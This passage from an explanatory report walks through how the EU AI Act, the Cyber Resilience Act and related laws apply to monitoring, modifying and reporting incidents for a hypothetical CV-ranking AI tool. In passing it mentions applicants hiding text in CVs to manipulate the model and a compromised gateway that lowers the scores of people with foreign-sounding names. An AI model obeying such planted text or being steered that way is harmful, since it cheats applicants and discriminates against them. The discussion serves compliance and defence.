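In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission considers that this applies only once the Official Journal has cited a standard. Until then, readers normally have to buy the text, and DIN sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80. The software company can easily afford this, but the price may deter a volunteer who maintains a gateway library and might have comments on the draft.

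In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies a larger part in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These two aims can conflict, because tight deadlines favour organisations that can assign full-time staff. The proposals come too late to affect how the experts wrote prEN 18282.

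## What must a provider do when threats or components change after release?

After release, the provider of a high-risk AI system must monitor it, correct it if it stops meeting the AI Act's requirements, assess it again after certain changes and report serious incidents. The duty to reassess is the hardest to apply to a system like the ranking tool, because suppliers can change important parts of the tool without telling the provider.

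The software company probably has nothing to report under the AI Act before 2 December 2027. The duties to monitor and to report incidents, in Chapter IX, have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But those sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a tool already on the market comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027.

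### Monitoring and correction

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* defines post-market monitoring as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience with its system, in order to find out when the system needs immediate correction. *Article 72* requires the provider to gather data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, from deployers or other sources, and to check that the system still meets the requirements. Waiting for complaints is therefore not enough, although the effort can be proportionate to the risks.

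The software company could repeat its fixed test on 200 CVs every week, rerun its attack tests when someone publishes a new way of hiding text, and follow the warnings about its main components. It could also look for patterns that no single employer would notice. Suppose tampering lowers the share of women the tool shortlists to 15%, while the share of men stays at 20%. In one vacancy with 15 women and 15 men, the gap between the two shares has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Across 200 vacancies, about a week's use at 10,000 vacancies a year, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, and chance is unlikely to explain a new 5-point gap.

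The same check for ethnic origin needs more sensitive data. The new Article 4a allows a provider to use such data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and only under strict safeguards.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it has to exist before release. The Omnibus dropped the planned compulsory template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to tools like this one.

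Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system immediately, and to inform deployers, if monitoring gives it reason to think the system no longer meets the requirements. A newly published attack doesn't by itself put the software company in breach, because Article 15 doesn't require systems to be immune to attack. But if the company finds that the attack gets 30% of weak CVs onto the shortlist, it has to act. It could stop scoring PDFs the same day and ask recruiters to read those CVs themselves until it has repaired the converter.

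The provider must also inform the market surveillance authority immediately if the system presents an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed, so it can cover a dangerous flaw that no attacker has used yet.

### Which changes require a new assessment?

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

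The word "affects" is ambiguous. The more sensible reading covers only changes that could worsen compliance or make the earlier test results unreliable. A literal reading would also cover patches that improve security, and penalising providers for such patches would make systems less secure.

The exception for planned changes probably covers all AI systems, though this is also open to dispute. The definition in Article 3(23) includes only changes "not foreseen or planned", whatever the type of system. Article 43(4) contains a more detailed exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A strict reader could conclude that other systems, such as the ranking tool, have no exception, but that would leave the quoted words in Article 3(23) with almost no effect.

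| Change to the ranking tool | Likely result | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway patch that closes a flaw and changes nothing else | No new assessment | Clear |
| A new version of the hosted model | New assessment, unless the original documentation planned for it | Disputed, mainly over how detailed the plan must be |
| An unannounced change by the model company | Investigation and correction, then a new assessment if the old results no longer hold | Disputed, because the Act doesn't specify whose changes count |

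Some security patches are more complicated than the one in the table. For example, a stricter filter for hidden text might reject legitimate CVs, so the software company would have to repeat its accuracy and fairness tests before deciding whether the change is substantial.

Replacing the model is probably a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. Recital 128 of the Act lists a change of operating system as one that may affect compliance, and replacing the model that computes the scores is a much larger change. Kurakin and colleagues tested successive Gemini models and found that security can also differ greatly between versions.

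The software company could plan for this change in its original documentation. It could state that it will move to newer versions of the same model, fine-tune them on the same applications, and release the result only if it passes the original tests with the original limits. Merely reserving the right to replace the model would hardly count, because an assessor would have no specific plan to evaluate.

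If the change requires a new assessment, the software company can carry it out itself. It has to repeat the tests, update the file and sign a new declaration. The provider of a face recognition system might have to return to a notified body.

A tool that is exempt from the Act because it was on sale before December 2027 is in a weaker position, because it never had an initial conformity assessment. Its provider therefore has no assessed plan to rely on when the model company retires the old model. A "significant change" ends the exemption, and Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

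The rules are hardest to apply to unannounced changes. Article 3(23) refers to a change to the system without specifying who makes it. On a literal reading, the model company could substantially modify the ranking tool by updating its own servers, and the software company would unknowingly be offering an unassessed system. The model company might become the tool's provider, because Article 25 gives that role to a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. The legislators can hardly have intended this. It is more workable to expect the software company to act once it knows of the change, or should have known from proper monitoring.

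Gradual changes are easy to miss. If each update raises the average score by 0.5 points, no weekly comparison will show a change of 1.2 points, which is three standard errors in the fixed test. After six updates, the total change is 3 points, or more than seven standard errors. The company should therefore compare each week's results with both the previous week's and those of the version it originally assessed.

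### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

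The provider must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority of each member state where it occurred. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system probably caused the harm, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means illegal conduct that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The period can sometimes start when the deployer learns of the incident, so an employer that waits ten days before calling the software company might leave that company only five days to report.

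The theft of credentials alone would often fall outside this definition. If a thief uses the software company's model key, the company is billed for that use, which is not normally one of the four harms. The answer is less certain if the thief also copies thousands of CVs, because data protection is a fundamental right and the theft may reveal that someone broke the security rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

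The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would narrow the third category to infringements that "significantly interfere" with fundamental rights "on a large scale". The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. This is a reasonable concern, but Article 3(49) contains no such condition. If the tool rejected all the women who applied for one vacancy, the incident would be reportable under the Act's text but might not be under the draft. The draft is not binding, and the consultation on it closed in November 2025.

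There is a stronger case for treating manipulated rankings as a serious incident. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. An attacker who controlled the gateway could produce the same result by lowering the scores of people with foreign-sounding names. EU discrimination law does not require intent, so employers that relied on those scores could be in breach without knowing it. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, and indirect effects count.

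By contrast, an applicant who uses hidden text to take someone else's place on a shortlist cheats that person but doesn't necessarily cause discrimination on a protected ground. Many successful prompt injections would therefore never appear in the serious-incident reports.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the causes. The Act applies this limit to investigations, but the European Commission reads it more broadly in the draft and mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. This could conflict with the duty to correct a system immediately. The software company can satisfy both duties by disconnecting an infected server, copying its disks and logs, and sending a short first report before it rebuilds anything.

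Under Article 55, which the draft does not cover, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

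Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires manufacturers to report certain security problems, whether or not they have harmed anyone. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026, fifteen months before most of the CRA. According to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), a manufacturer must notify a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of actively exploited vulnerabilities in its product and severe incidents that affect the product's security.

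| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. A published fix alone would therefore not have required a manufacturer to report LiteLLM's database flaw in its product. An incident counts as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product or its users' systems, so a compromised gateway release would qualify. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

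The duty covers products sold before it began, including products that manufacturers no longer support. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, and that they can report voluntarily if they are unsure how to classify an event.

Open-source stewards, such as foundations, have a more limited duty. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes their reporting as starting "once applicable", whereas manufacturers already have to report. The CRA's article on stewards is not among the provisions that started early, so their duty probably begins in December 2027.

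A manufacturer submits one report through ENISA's online platform. The CSIRT that receives it normally shares it with CSIRTs in other countries but, according to the European Commission, can delay doing so in exceptional cases on cybersecurity grounds. A delay can be useful because details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

Early experience mostly concerns the reporting platform. It was not yet live on 29 June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live*. On 19 August, 23 days before the reporting duty began, the certification body SIQ noted in its *Reminder* (2026) that instructions were available but the final address for submitting reports had not been published. On 14 September, Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live. Manufacturers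 therefore had little time to practise with it, but the late launch does not show that they are missing their deadlines.

### A gateway compromise on a Monday

Suppose an attacker compromises the gateway library in early 2028, when all these rules apply. A foundation maintains the library. The software company is based in Belgium and has 40 customers in Belgium, France and the Netherlands. Its tool includes an email plug-in that depends on the company's servers, so the CRA covers both the plug-in and the servers.

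| Time | What happens | Reports that become due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The attacker publishes a malicious version, and the tool's servers soon install it | None, because nobody has noticed |
| Monday, 14:00 | A researcher alerts the foundation, which withdraws the version and publishes a warning | The foundation's early warning to its CSIRT and ENISA, by Tuesday at 14:00 |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The software company reads the warning, disconnects its servers and finds that someone has copied 3,000 CVs | Its early warning to the Belgian CSIRT and ENISA, by Wednesday at 09:00, and its fuller notification, by Friday at 09:00 |
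| Tuesday, 12:00 | The company tells the employers about the CVs and asks the model company to cancel the stolen key | Each affected employer's report to its data protection authority, by Friday at 12:00 |
| Second Monday, 10:00 | The company discovers that the gateway lowered the scores of people with foreign-sounding names in all three countries | Its report to the market surveillance authorities of all three countries, within 15 days or possibly two |
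| One month after the fuller notification | The company completes its investigation of the compromise | Its final report under the CRA |

The employers report the theft of the CVs because they decide why and how the CVs are used, which makes them "controllers" under the GDPR. The software company handles the CVs on their behalf and must tell them about the theft without undue delay. Each employer then has 72 hours to report it to a data protection authority, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. One compromise could therefore lead to as many as 40 separate reports.

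Other deadlines depend on the customer. A bank would also have to consider DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Under DORA, a bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it. A compromised recruitment tool would seldom be a major incident for a bank. A large hospital could face 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential and important organisations, but only if the incident were significant under that law.

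The two-day reporting limit would apply if the altered scores amounted to a widespread infringement. It is unclear whether they did, because the definition depends partly on whether the provider or the employers committed the infringement. The company should send a report within two days, even if it is incomplete, rather than rely on the longer period.

The CRA deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the malware. If it had read the warning on Monday afternoon and found the malware that day, they would have started then. Reading warnings late postpones the deadlines, but a provider that never checks for warnings may breach its monitoring duty.

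If recruiters used the tool only in a browser, the CRA would probably not cover it. The company would then have no duty under Article 14 of the CRA to tell the CSIRT or ENISA about the attack, even though the attacker had stolen the same CVs from the same servers.

### A single reporting point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA. ENISA would build it on the CRA platform. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to authorities from 72 to 96 hours and require those reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk.

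The single entry point was proposed in a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, and the regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026 doesn't create one. The bill left out serious-incident reports under the AI Act, so even if legislators adopted it unchanged, the software company would still have to report the altered scores separately.

### Penalties

The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for breaching Article 25(4) as for breaching a provider's main duties, including corrective action and conformity assessment. For a software company with a turnover of €2 million, that maximum is €60,000.

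This fine applies less clearly to a failure to report a serious incident, because Article 99(4), which lists the breaches that carry the fine, does not mention Articles 72 or 73. A provider with no monitoring system or reporting procedure breaches the quality management duty in Article 17, so the fine can apply. But if a provider has a proper procedure and fails to follow it once, the penalty may depend on national law, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for every infringement.

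The European Union closed this gap for systems that the AI Office supervises, mostly those developed by the same company or group as the model they use. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can impose the fine for breaching any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). It can also impose daily payments to make a company cooperate with an investigation or carry out an order. These payments are limited to 5% of average daily income or turnover, which is about €1.4 million a day for a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion.

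Under the CRA, a manufacturer that breaches its reporting duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The theoretical maximum for the small software company is therefore €15 million, 250 times its maximum under the AI Act, though authorities must take its size into account. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. The fines apply only from 11 December 2027, so manufacturers face no EU-level fine for breaching the reporting duties during the first fifteen months.
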